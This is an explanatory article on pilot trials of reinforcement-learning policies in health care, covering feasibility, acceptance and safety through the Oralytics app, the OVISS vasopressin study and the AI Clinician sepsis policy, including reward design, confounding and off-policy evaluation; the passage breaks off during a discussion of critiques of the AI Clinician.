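# Reinforcement learning in patient care: what pilot trials should establish about feasibility, acceptance and safety

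## What is a learned health policy, and what is a pilot of one for?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. In patient care, it suits decisions that recur for the same person, such as when to send a reminder, how much insulin to give today, or how much fluid a patient in septic shock needs over the next few hours. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that takes the information available about a patient at a given moment and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. A pilot trial uses the policy with a small number of patients so that researchers can decide whether a larger trial is worth running and how to run it.

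### State, action, reward and policy

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, is a simple example. Each participant gets an electric toothbrush with sensors and installs the app on a phone. An hour before the person's usual morning and evening brushing times, the program decides whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or a chance to win a small gift. It makes 140 of these decisions per person over 70 days.

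*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the app in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the information available to the program at each decision: whether it is morning or evening, how well the person brushed over the past week, how many prompts they received in that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. The two actions are sending a prompt and not sending one. The reward, which the program is designed to maximize, is a number computed afterwards, mainly from brushing quality. The policy turns the state into a probability of sending a prompt, and the program then makes a random draw with that probability.

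The program randomizes its choices because one that always took the action that looked best would stop learning about the other, and an early mistake could last for the whole trial. Trying actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn their effects, is called exploration. Oralytics explores with a version of Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. The program models the benefit of a prompt as a weighted sum of the features in the state and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. If 80% of that distribution implies that a prompt would help in the present state, plain Thompson sampling sends one with probability 0.8. Oralytics smooths this calculation and keeps the probability away from 0 and 1, so that both actions always remain possible.

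So far the program looks only one step ahead, and that can mislead it. A prompt that gets someone to brush tonight may also make them a little more likely to ignore tomorrow's. A contextual bandit, the simple form of RL, leaves the second effect out: it picks the action with the best expected immediate reward in the present state. Fuller forms of RL add up rewards over many decisions. In a common version, which Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, set out, the program looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

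R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward after the first decision, R₂ the reward after the second, and γ a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. The effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) decisions. With γ = 0 the horizon is a single decision and the program is back to being a bandit. With γ = 0.9 it is ten decisions, or five days of brushing. A longer horizon is not a free gain, because estimates of distant rewards are noisy. A smaller γ reduces the noise but biases the policy towards short-term results, and with so few decisions per person a designer may well accept the bias.

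The Oralytics team kept the bandit and changed the reward. In place of brushing quality Q alone, the program receives

R = Q − C

where C is a cost that the designers attach to sending a prompt. The cost is zero if no prompt goes out. If one does, the program pays a first charge when the person has been brushing well and has already had many prompts that week, and a second charge when the week's prompts pass another threshold. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, wanted an algorithm simple enough to run stably and unattended on sparse, noisy data, yet one that still took account of a prompt's effect on later prompts. The price is that the designers have to approximate the size of the delayed effect themselves. That is tolerable for toothbrushing. It would be much harder in septic shock, where the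 outcome that matters is survival and comes only after a long run of doses, and where systems such as the AI Clinician, a dosing policy learned from intensive-care records, therefore plan over many steps.

### Frozen and online policies

Researchers learn a frozen policy before the trial, usually from existing records, and don't change it while they treat patients. An online policy keeps updating from patients' data during the trial. A frozen policy can still treat the same patient differently over time, because its decisions depend on the patient's current state. For example, a fixed rule that sends a prompt on the evening after a bad week might send a patient one in March but not in April, because the patient's state has changed.

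In Oralytics the rule changed as well. Every Sunday morning the program refitted its model to the full history of states, actions and rewards, and used the new version for the week ahead. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, explain that a single model served everyone because one person provided too little data to learn from. Whether a participant received a prompt therefore depended partly on how other participants had brushed in earlier weeks.

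Frozen policies are attractive in medicine because developers can tune them, check them against records and show their recommendations to clinicians before any patient is involved. Trella and colleagues point out that an online algorithm cannot be fully validated until the trial is over, because it produces its policies during the trial.

A policy may need to learn online because old data can be a poor guide to new patients, and sometimes the right data do not exist. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) reports that the earlier study that informed the design of Oralytics tracked 32 users for 28 days and sent them no messages. Such data can show how people brush, but not how they respond to a prompt. Populations also change. Gazi and colleagues give the example of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, whose successive versions went to sedentary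 adults in the Midwest of the United States, adults with mild hypertension in the Northwest and adults with obesity in the Southwest. They contrast this with a program that used a frozen policy to beat champion players of the racing video game Gran Turismo. Its developers could train it in a faithful simulator of a game whose rules did not change, whereas no simulator of that quality exists for patients.

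The choice between an online policy and a fixed one has tended to depend on how much harm a bad decision could do. Most trials of online policies have tested messages and other support for exercise, weight loss, taking medication, cutting down on cannabis and similar behaviour. Policies for insulin dosing and sepsis treatment have mostly been learned from hospital records and not updated during use.

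### An algorithm as the treatment, and an algorithm that allocates treatments

RL is also used in clinical trials in a quite different role. Suppose a cancer trial compares three doses, and after forty patients the middle dose looks best. An algorithm can then assign more of the later patients to that dose. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) develops such a method, using Thompson sampling to balance benefit against safety in short trials in fields such as oncology and dermatology. The algorithm makes one decision per patient. When the trial ends, doctors have learned about the doses and no longer need the algorithm.

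In Oralytics the algorithm is part of what the patient receives. It makes many decisions about each person, and if the app works, patients will go on using it. Gazi and colleagues call this kind of use an adaptive intervention, and the kind in the cancer example an adaptive experiment. Confusing the two leads people to apply the wrong guidance. A draft international guideline on drug trials, the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes to the trial itself, such as its sample size or choice of doses, based on interim data. It applies directly to the cancer example, but is much less useful for deciding whether to give patients a program that updates its decision rules every Sunday.

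The distinction is not perfectly clear, though. Oralytics was a micro-randomised trial, in which each participant is randomised again at every decision time. It had a single arm, and *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that all 79 participants received the app. The main comparison, between sending a prompt and not sending one, therefore relies on the policy's own random choices. The same probabilities are used both to treat participants and to run the experiment. These aims conflict as the program learns, because good treatment means sending prompts only where they help, but a good comparison needs plenty of both actions. This is one reason the designers kept the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

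### What stays fixed when the policy does not

Researchers running a drug trial assume that the last patient to enrol receives the same treatment as the first. The dose may vary, but doctors vary it by a written rule. A frozen policy meets this assumption reasonably well, as a more complicated version of a dosing chart, but an online policy changes during the trial. The first people to join Oralytics received prompts that depended heavily on the designers' starting assumptions. People who joined months later received prompts from a model fitted to data from everyone before them. If the team ran the trial again with similar participants, the random draws alone would produce a different series of policies.

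The average result of such a trial therefore reflects the learning procedure as a whole, given its starting assumptions, how long it ran and how many people took part, rather than any single policy. Because pooling lets one person's data alter another person's treatment, the usual statistical assumption that participants are independent fails. A good average also does not necessarily mean that the final version of the policy is good, since most participants never received that version.

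Researchers can hold the procedure fixed, including the variables in the state, the definition of the reward, the starting assumptions and the schedule of updates. Gazi and colleagues say that teams often have to specify all of this in advance, especially in clinical trials, and cannot alter it midway without invalidating the results. Trella and colleagues add that if engineers make ad hoc changes during a trial, other scientists cannot tell exactly which intervention the participants had, and so cannot repeat it. Small changes matter more here than in most software because a minor early change can grow into a large difference in outcomes. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, describe a feedback loop in which the program's decisions influence people's behaviour, the behaviour becomes new data, and the data shape later decisions.

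Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, drew on a panel of experts to write DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting the first live tests of clinical AI. The experts disagreed about whether a system should be changed during its evaluation. In a comparative trial such changes are questionable unless the protocol provides for them, and some researchers would forbid them entirely. In early tests, careful and openly reported revisions can improve the system before a fixed version goes into a larger trial. For an online policy, it is sensible to count weekly updates under a written procedure as part of the treatment, and a new reward definition in week six as a revision, which should be made during the pilot. Oralytics roughly followed this order. Ten people used a pilot version of the algorithm in spring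 2023, and the final version went into the main trial that autumn.

### What a pilot should settle

A pilot prepares for a definitive trial, which has enough participants to measure whether a treatment works. Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, the reporting standard for randomised pilot trials, define a pilot as a study that carries out the future trial, or part of it, on a smaller scale to learn whether the larger trial can and should go ahead, and how. They advise against formal tests of effectiveness, for which a pilot usually has too few participants. They recommend building in a decision about what happens next, if possible with criteria set beforehand for going ahead, going ahead with amendments, or stopping. For instance, a team might decide to proceed only if the system delivers a usable decision 95% of the time. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to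 pilot trials* criticises studies that are called pilots because they had few patients or a single site, with no clear intention of a main study to follow.

The two guidelines differ in how much they emphasize safety. Eldridge and colleagues regard it as usually less important in pilots than in early drug trials, because a pilot mainly tests whether the research is practicable. Vasey and colleagues want early studies of clinical AI to stress safety much as phase 1 and phase 2 drug trials do, since even a small difference between the patients in the training data and those in the clinic can change how a system performs. The second view is more convincing for learned policies. The pilot may be the first time a policy changes anyone's care, even if it has already looked good in records or in shadow mode, where it runs on real patients' data without showing its output to the staff who treat them.

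A pilot of a learned policy should therefore establish feasibility, acceptance and safety. The policy and its trial are feasible if the team can recruit people, get the data in time for each decision, deliver the action, and store what the later analysis needs. Acceptance is whether patients and clinicians will use the system. For an app, that means people keep it and open it. For advice to doctors, the basic measure is the adoption rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians carry out. For safety, the pilot should establish which harms it can rule out. If a few dozen patients complete the trial without an injury, that rules out only harms that are fairly common.

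How much weight each of these deserves depends on what a wrong action can do and on who can stop it.

| Use | Severity of a wrong action | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Message timing (tooth-brushing prompts, diabetes texts) | Usually low: annoyance, a missed reminder, or a person who gives up on the app | The program sends the message; the patient decides whether to act on it |
| Insulin advice in hospital | High: too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours | The treating clinician |
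| Sepsis dosing advice | Very high: too much or too little fluid or blood-pressure medication can contribute to organ failure or death | The intensive-care clinician |

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists insulin adjustment and sepsis management among the possible uses of RL, and it treats RL as support for clinicians' judgment, never a replacement for it. This protects patients but complicates the pilot, because the dose a patient receives depends on both the policy and the clinician. If no patient is harmed, the policy's recommendations may have been good, or clinicians may have caught the bad ones in time. To tell which happened, researchers need a record of every recommendation, including those that clinicians rejected.

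## How can a learned policy harm patients?

A learned policy can harm patients through faults in its design, such as a poor reward or misleading training records. It can also cause harm later, when it experiments on patients, is used on patients unlike those in its data, or acts too often. Design faults are easy to miss because few teams test their policies on anything but old records. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies of healthcare policies learned from records in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. Only three studies had evaluated a policy in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

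### A reward that stands in badly for health

Health is hard to express as an hourly number, so designers reward things that hospitals measure, such as blood pressure. A policy may then raise a patient's blood pressure without helping the patient.

The OVISS study illustrates the difficulty. In septic shock, an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and may add a second drug, vasopressin, if the first is not enough. It is uncertain when to add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then froze it. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy either starts vasopressin or waits.

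Hrishee Vaidya, who also worked on the Frost study, describes the reward in *OVISS*, a critical appraisal from The Bottom Line. The policy gains 1 point for every hour the patient survives and loses 20 if the patient dies. It gains 3 points when a score of organ failure improves, and 1 point each for a fall in lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), a recovery in blood pressure and a lower norepinephrine dose. Vaidya points out that the policy earns 24 survival points for a patient who leaves intensive care for an ordinary ward after 24 hours, and the same total for a patient who dies in intensive care after 44 hours (44 − 20). With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the first stay is worth about 21.4 points at the outset and the second about 22.8, so the death scores higher when only survival and death are counted.

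Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, also object that small hourly rewards can add up to outweigh the penalty for death. The reward point for a lower norepinephrine dose looks especially doubtful. Vasopressin can partly replace norepinephrine, so adding it tends to lower the norepinephrine dose whether or not the patient recovers. Murray and colleagues report that vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the doses of drugs such as norepinephrine in randomised trials, but that the evidence for fewer deaths was of low certainty. A policy could therefore learn from this reward to start vasopressin in nearly everyone, even if the drug prevented no deaths. In the external hospitals where the OVISS team checked its policy, doctors started vasopressin in 31% of patients and the policy would have started it in 87%. The reward favours starting vasopressin more often, though it may not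 be the cause of that gap.

### Records in which sicker patients got more treatment

Doctors treat sicker-looking patients more aggressively. In the records, aggressive treatment is therefore associated with death even where it helps, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. A hypothetical example with 200 patients shows the arithmetic.

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 severe patients | 80 patients, 40 die (50%) | 20 patients, 12 die (60%) |
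| 100 mild patients | 20 patients, 1 dies (5%) | 80 patients, 8 die (10%) |
| All 200 | 100 patients, 41 die (41%) | 100 patients, 20 die (20%) |

The high dose is better than the low dose for both severely and mildly ill patients. But 41% of the patients who got the high dose died, compared with 20% of those who got the low dose, because four out of five high-dose patients were severely ill to begin with.

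If the policy's state leaves out severity, the program has only the bottom row to learn from, and it learns to withhold the high dose. If it then gave all 200 patients the low dose, 60 severe patients and 10 mild ones would die. That is 70 deaths, compared with 61 under the doctors' decisions and 55 if everyone had received the high dose. Mortality would rise from 30.5% to 35%, rather than fall to 20% as expected from the raw figures.

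When the records do include severity, an analyst can correct the comparison by weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of getting the dose they got. Severe patients had an 80% chance of the high dose, so each severe patient who got it counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. Mild patients had a 20% chance, so each mild patient who got it counts five times. The weighted total of deaths on the high dose is 40 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 55, which is correct. The same calculation for the low dose gives 70.

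This corrects only for what the staff recorded. The Bottom Line lists several things that doctors may consider before starting vasopressin but that the OVISS data lacked, including heart ultrasound, the patient's response to fluids and capillary refill (the time colour takes to return to pressed skin). Sepsis research in general has this problem. A 2026 review, *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, suggests that observational studies of giving blood-pressure drugs early may have reached conflicting conclusions because the sickest patients get the drugs soonest.

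### Actions too rare in the data to judge

Suppose that 30% of patients die whatever dose they get, and that the records hold hundreds of patients on the common doses but only three on an unusual one. All three will survive about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and the unusual dose will then look perfect. A program that compares many doses in many patient states will find many such flukes, and it will tend to choose them because it selects the action with the highest estimate.

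Planning ahead spreads the error. Many programs estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after action a in state s, by repeatedly applying

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. If one of those actions has an inflated value because hardly anyone tried it, the formula copies the inflated value back to s, and from there to the states that lead to s. OVISS used a method from this family. The Bottom Line objects that it let the policy choose actions that no doctor had taken in a comparable situation, without any penalty for doing so. Some newer methods, such as conservative Q-learning, deliberately mark down actions that have little support in the data.

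OVISS had little overlap between policy and practice, even with only two actions. In 2,362 patients, doctors gave vasopressin at some point and the policy also recommended it, but both chose the same hour in only 338 of them (14%). The evidence about what happens when doctors follow the policy exactly, including its timing, therefore comes from a small part of the data. Analysts can give those patients more weight, but then a few unusual cases may determine the result.

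### Measurements and doses in the wrong order

Hospital staff measure and treat at irregular times, but most RL methods are designed for decisions at regular steps. Researchers usually bin the data, which means cutting the record into equal intervals and averaging within each. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found that researchers had resampled their data to regular intervals in 43 of them. Four hours is a standard interval in sepsis research.

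A program may average a patient's blood glucose over an interval, such as 8:00 to noon. If glucose jumps at 10:00 and a nurse raises the insulin rate in response at 10:20, the average may include readings taken after the nurse acted. To avoid pairing an action with later readings, researchers use measurements from the previous interval. But in the resulting data, the nurse appears to have raised the insulin in response to normal readings before 8:00, and the jump in glucose appears to follow the insulin. A policy trained on many such cases could learn that insulin raises blood sugar. Averaging also hides dangerous readings: 3 mmol/L is too low and 11 is too high, but their average is 7, which looks safe.

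Frost and colleagues looked for these errors in MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Binning reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70% of the pairs in which a glucose reading and an insulin change fell in the same interval. They then ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. A competent simulated clinician that acted at irregular times generated the training records. The team trained three algorithms on these records, both with the original timing and after resampling to steps of ten minutes, two hours and four hours. Every resulting policy then treated the virtual patients.

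Resampling reduced performance by up to 60%. All the policies trained on four-hour data did worse than the simulated clinician they had learned from. Retrospective evaluation of the binned data did not reveal this, since it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Ten-minute steps did not solve the problem either, because the policies learned to rely on being able to correct the dose every ten minutes, so a dose meant to be brief could last much longer.

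The simulated clinician made decisions at random intervals, while real staff come back sooner when a patient gets worse, so the size of the loss may differ on a ward. But the choice of interval does matter in real sepsis data. Sun's *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compared several intervals and got the best and most stable policies overall with steps of one or two hours.

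### What OVISS can and cannot prove

The OVISS team tested its policy on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. For each hour, they noted whether the doctors' treatment matched the policy's, and they used inverse-probability weights to adjust for recorded differences between patients. Agreement with the policy was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

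Others soon read this association as a reason to start vasopressin earlier. CHEST Physician's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, presents it as an effect. However, the article quotes an intensive-care doctor, Natalie Achamallah, who warns that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. A 2026 review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, counts OVISS among the emerging evidence for starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses.

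The result establishes only that patients whose care matched the policy died less often than patients who looked similar in the records but whose care did not match. It does not establish that following the policy would have saved patients in the second group, because something missing from the records could account for the difference in deaths.

Severity would tend to make vasopressin look harmful, as it did the high dose in the table, so it is not the obvious explanation. A better one, which Kalimouttou and colleagues mention, is that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which helps patients in other ways. A decision to stop active treatment could also make the drug look beneficial. If doctors and family agree to move a dying patient to comfort care, nobody starts vasopressin. The inputs that The Bottom Line lists include nothing about such decisions, so the policy may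 go on recommending the drug, and the death then counts as one that followed disagreement with the policy.

The authors' defence starts with the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

Inverting the odds ratio of 0.81 gives 1.23. Because death was common in these patients, the square root of 1.23, which is 1.11, approximates the risk ratio better, and the formula then gives the published E-value of 1.46. A factor linked to both agreement and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each could therefore account for the whole result. For 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, the E-value is about 1.27. Murray and colleagues conclude that fairly small unobserved differences could matter. A decision to withdraw treatment multiplies the risk of death and could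 easily be a strong enough factor.

The team also checked for an effect that should not exist, and found that agreement with the policy did not predict whether deaths fell in odd or even hours. This gives some reassurance about the statistical method, but the test would miss bias from close monitoring, which affects whether a patient dies but not whether the death falls in an odd or even hour. The other test is more persuasive. If early treatment were merely a mark of attentive doctors, a blanket rule of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock should also have appeared beneficial, but it showed no benefit.

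Other checks weakened the finding. With a discount factor of 0.95, which shortens the planning horizon from 100 hours to 20, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1. The results were not statistically significant with two-hour steps or when every part of the reward had equal weight. Murray and colleagues note that equal weights make death count for even less, so this last result is weak evidence about whether the finding would hold with a reward centred on survival. They suggest testing such a reward.

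Patient records can make a conflicting rule look as good as the learned policy. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a single centre where the protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and not before. In-hospital mortality was 31% when doctors followed the protocol and 53% when they did not, and the association remained after adjustment for severity. But the OVISS policy starts vasopressin in half of its patients at or below a norepinephrine dose of 0.20, when this protocol would have doctors wait, and it too is associated with better outcomes. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, offers another interpretation, in which the severity of sepsis when vasopressin starts mattered most for survival, rather than the exact timing.

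Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials should come before any use at the bedside. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial of a related question, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between adding vasopressin at a low threshold (0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute of norepinephrine or its equivalent) and at a high one (0.4). What appear to be its results came out in October 2026. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports no benefit from earlier vasopressin among 3,959 patients in 13 US hospitals. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026), which attributes the research to Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City, also reports no gain in survival.

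The trial counts against the simple lesson that many readers took from OVISS, that earlier is better. It does not refute the OVISS policy, which chooses a different moment for each patient. The policy's defenders can point out that, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, outcomes in OVISS got worse when doctors started vasopressin even earlier than the policy advised, and that a threshold of 0.1 may often be too early. The case for using the policy now depends on how well it chooses the moment for each patient, which no trial has tested.

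### Exploration that gives some patients a worse action

An online policy will try some actions that are worse than the alternative. For example, an insulin program might have two doses to choose from and always use each with a probability of at least 10%. Suppose one dose causes low blood sugar in 2% of uses and the other in 6%. Before the program has learned anything, it uses them equally often, and 1,000 decisions cause about 20 more episodes than the better dose alone would. Once it has found the better dose, it still uses the other about 100 times in 1,000, which causes about four extra episodes.

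Frost and colleagues consider such risks unjustifiable outside a formal trial. An ordinary randomised trial also gives some patients the worse treatment, but doctors have considered both treatments in advance and judged them acceptable. A learning program without limits could try a dose that no doctor would consider for that patient, and try it again at the next decision.

### Patients and practice that change after training

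A frozen policy relies on a given state meaning the same thing in use as it did in the training data. Suppose a high norepinephrine dose marked a very sick patient in the training data. If a hospital later uses norepinephrine earlier and more freely, the same dose will mark a less sick patient, and the policy will overtreat.

Hospitals already differ in when they add vasopressin. In the California records behind OVISS, doctors typically added it when norepinephrine reached 0.14 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center they waited until 0.6. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, list changes in documentation, treatment, patient mix and monitoring equipment among the reasons intensive-care models get worse over time. They add that definitions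 of sepsis also change, and that a model can fail in some groups of patients while still working in others.

An online policy can adapt to such changes, but only as fast as new data arrive. If it updates weekly and its model already includes data from many earlier patients, adapting may take months.

### Too many interventions, or too few

Messages or alerts that each seem worthwhile may do harm in total. Nguyen and colleagues describe alert fatigue in hospitals, where frequent false alarms erode clinicians' trust and they respond less. Clinicians may then miss an alert that matters. Similarly, someone using a phone app may turn off notifications and miss the useful ones. The Oralytics designers added a penalty for sending prompts to guard against this.

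The same can happen with drugs. The OVISS reward contains no term for side effects, and vasopressin has some, including loss of blood flow to the fingers or the gut. In a small exploratory comparison, de Nadal found atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in 47% of patients who were below the protocol's threshold for vasopressin but got it anyway, and in 13% of those who were above the threshold but did not get it. The comparison is too small to show that early vasopressin was the cause. But if a policy nearly triples the use of a drug, its reward should include a penalty for the drug's side effects.

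Too large a penalty for sending messages makes the policy send too few. Someone who ignores ten messages during a bad two weeks may get very few afterwards, so the program collects little evidence that they would respond now. If the program uses one model for everyone, a minority who benefit from messages can stop receiving them because most patients do not benefit.

### Which failures a pilot can reveal

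A pilot is well suited to finding faults that appear within days or weeks in most participants. It can show how often the policy acts and whether people stop responding. If the team records when every measurement and decision was made, it can check whether the program acted on stale readings or mistook an effect for a cause. The team can also count how often the policy recommends something that doctors in the training data rarely did and, for an online policy, how often participants got the action that looked worse. Clinicians may also detect a poor reward if they check whether patients who scored well actually did well.

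Confounding is much harder to expose. A pilot in which doctors can reject the advice can even recreate it, because doctors will reject the advice for patients who differ in ways the program cannot detect. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the policy with those whose doctors did not would then have the same weakness as OVISS, on a smaller scale. Only random assignment removes the problem, but a randomized trial would need nearly 1,500 patients in each arm to have 80% power to detect a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%.

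A pilot that runs for a few months in one hospital also cannot reveal much about change over time, because it may end before practice shifts or a new kind of patient arrives. Testing the policy on records from other hospitals and later years can show in advance where it is likely to fail, but the team still has to keep checking it for as long as it is in use.

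## What can be shown before the policy affects a patient?

Before a learned policy affects anyone's care, researchers can estimate its results from old records, search its recommendations for dangerous doses, test it on simulated patients, and run it on live data in shadow mode. They have tried or planned all of these with the AI Clinician, the sepsis dosing policy published in 2018. Its history supports Zhao's argument in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) that a good score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care, although such data can rule out policies that the records barely support.

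### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors such as norepinephrine and vasopressin. A team at Imperial College London and several American institutions developed it using data from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They then tested it on data from 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units elsewhere in the United States.

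The team cut each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar steps into 750 states. Each of the two treatments has five possible doses (none and four ranges of increasing size), which makes 25 combined actions. The program receives a reward only when the record ends, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

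To learn the policy, the team counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. It then computed which action in each state had the highest expected reward. The policy recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the test data, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have done so 30% of the time.

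Rewarding only survival avoids one of the problems with OVISS, because no number of good blood-pressure readings can outweigh a death. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, defend this choice by citing trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation worsened long-term survival. The drawback is that each patient provides only one measure of success, after a dozen or more decisions.

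In its announcement of the work, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London said that the system matched or beat the human doctors' decision 98% of the time. Nobody had observed this, because nobody had treated a patient according to the policy. The records contain only the outcome of the dose each patient received.

The team also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave close to the recommended doses. This is the same kind of association as in OVISS and has the same weakness. Very sick patients also need larger doses, so the dose they get can differ more from the recommended one. Some link between that difference and death would therefore appear even if the recommendations were worthless.

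### Estimating results from other people's decisions

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which uses sepsis as its running example, describes off-policy evaluation as the problem of computing the value of one policy from data produced by another. A common method is importance sampling. Analysts give extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the new policy would have. For patient i, the weight is

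wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the doctor took at step t, μ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that doctors took that action in that state, and ∏ means that the ratios for all the steps are multiplied together. The estimated value of the policy is then

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Gᵢ is the patient's total discounted reward. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes this the weighted version of the method, which the AI Clinician team used.

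When a policy always gives the high dose and there is only one decision, these are the same inverse-probability weights that corrected the death counts in the earlier example of 200 patients. They work well in that case, again provided that the reasons for treatment were recorded.

### Why long treatments leave so few records

The longer the treatment, the fewer patients the method can use. Suppose a policy is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in a given state, and doctors agree with it half the time at each of 10 steps. A patient gets a nonzero weight only if all 10 decisions match, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 10,000 patients, about 10 would count, each with a weight of 1,024.

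Suppose also that 20% of patients would die under the policy. There is then an 11% chance that all ten survive (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), and the estimated mortality is zero. Analysts often calculate the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling the records many times and repeating the estimate. This would not reveal the error, because if only survivors' records have any weight, every resample also gives an estimated mortality of zero.

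Researchers are more likely to be misled if they compare many policies and keep the best. The AI Clinician team built 500 models from different random selections of the Boston data and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound. It then tested that policy on the other hospitals' patients. This is a good safeguard against choosing a policy that scored well by chance, but it does not create more matching records.

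The average Boston record had 14.4 steps, so exact matches would have been very rare. To give the other patients some weight, the team evaluated a softened version of the policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. But if doctors are equally likely to choose the recommended action or a particular alternative at some step, a patient who gets the alternative still ends up with about 1/2,400 of the weight they would have had with a match. Nearly every patient therefore stays in the calculation, but most have almost no influence on the result.

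A useful check is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single patient has all the weight.

The team's published scores for the test hospitals were 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI policy (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7). On the reward scale, a patient who survives after a full 72-hour record of 18 steps scores 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84.3, and one who dies scores about −84.3. Hospital mortality in this group was 16.4%, so with full-length records the doctors should score about (83.6 − 16.4) × 0.843 ≈ 56.7, very close to their published score. The policy's 84.5 is about what it would score if nobody died. Survivors with shorter records score slightly more, so 84.3 is not an exact ceiling, but the policy's result looks much more like an estimate in which a few survivors have most of the weight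 than like a forecast.

The team has since predicted a much smaller effect. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the registry entry for a later study, gives a possible relative reduction in mortality of 10%, which in the test hospitals would be a fall from 16.4% to about 14.8%.

### The critics and the reply

Early in 2019, Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician, and Komorowski and colleagues answered it point by point. The most telling objection was that, in most of Jeter's runs, importance sampling rated a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to any patient with sepsis above the doctors' own treatment, although such a policy would plainly kill people.

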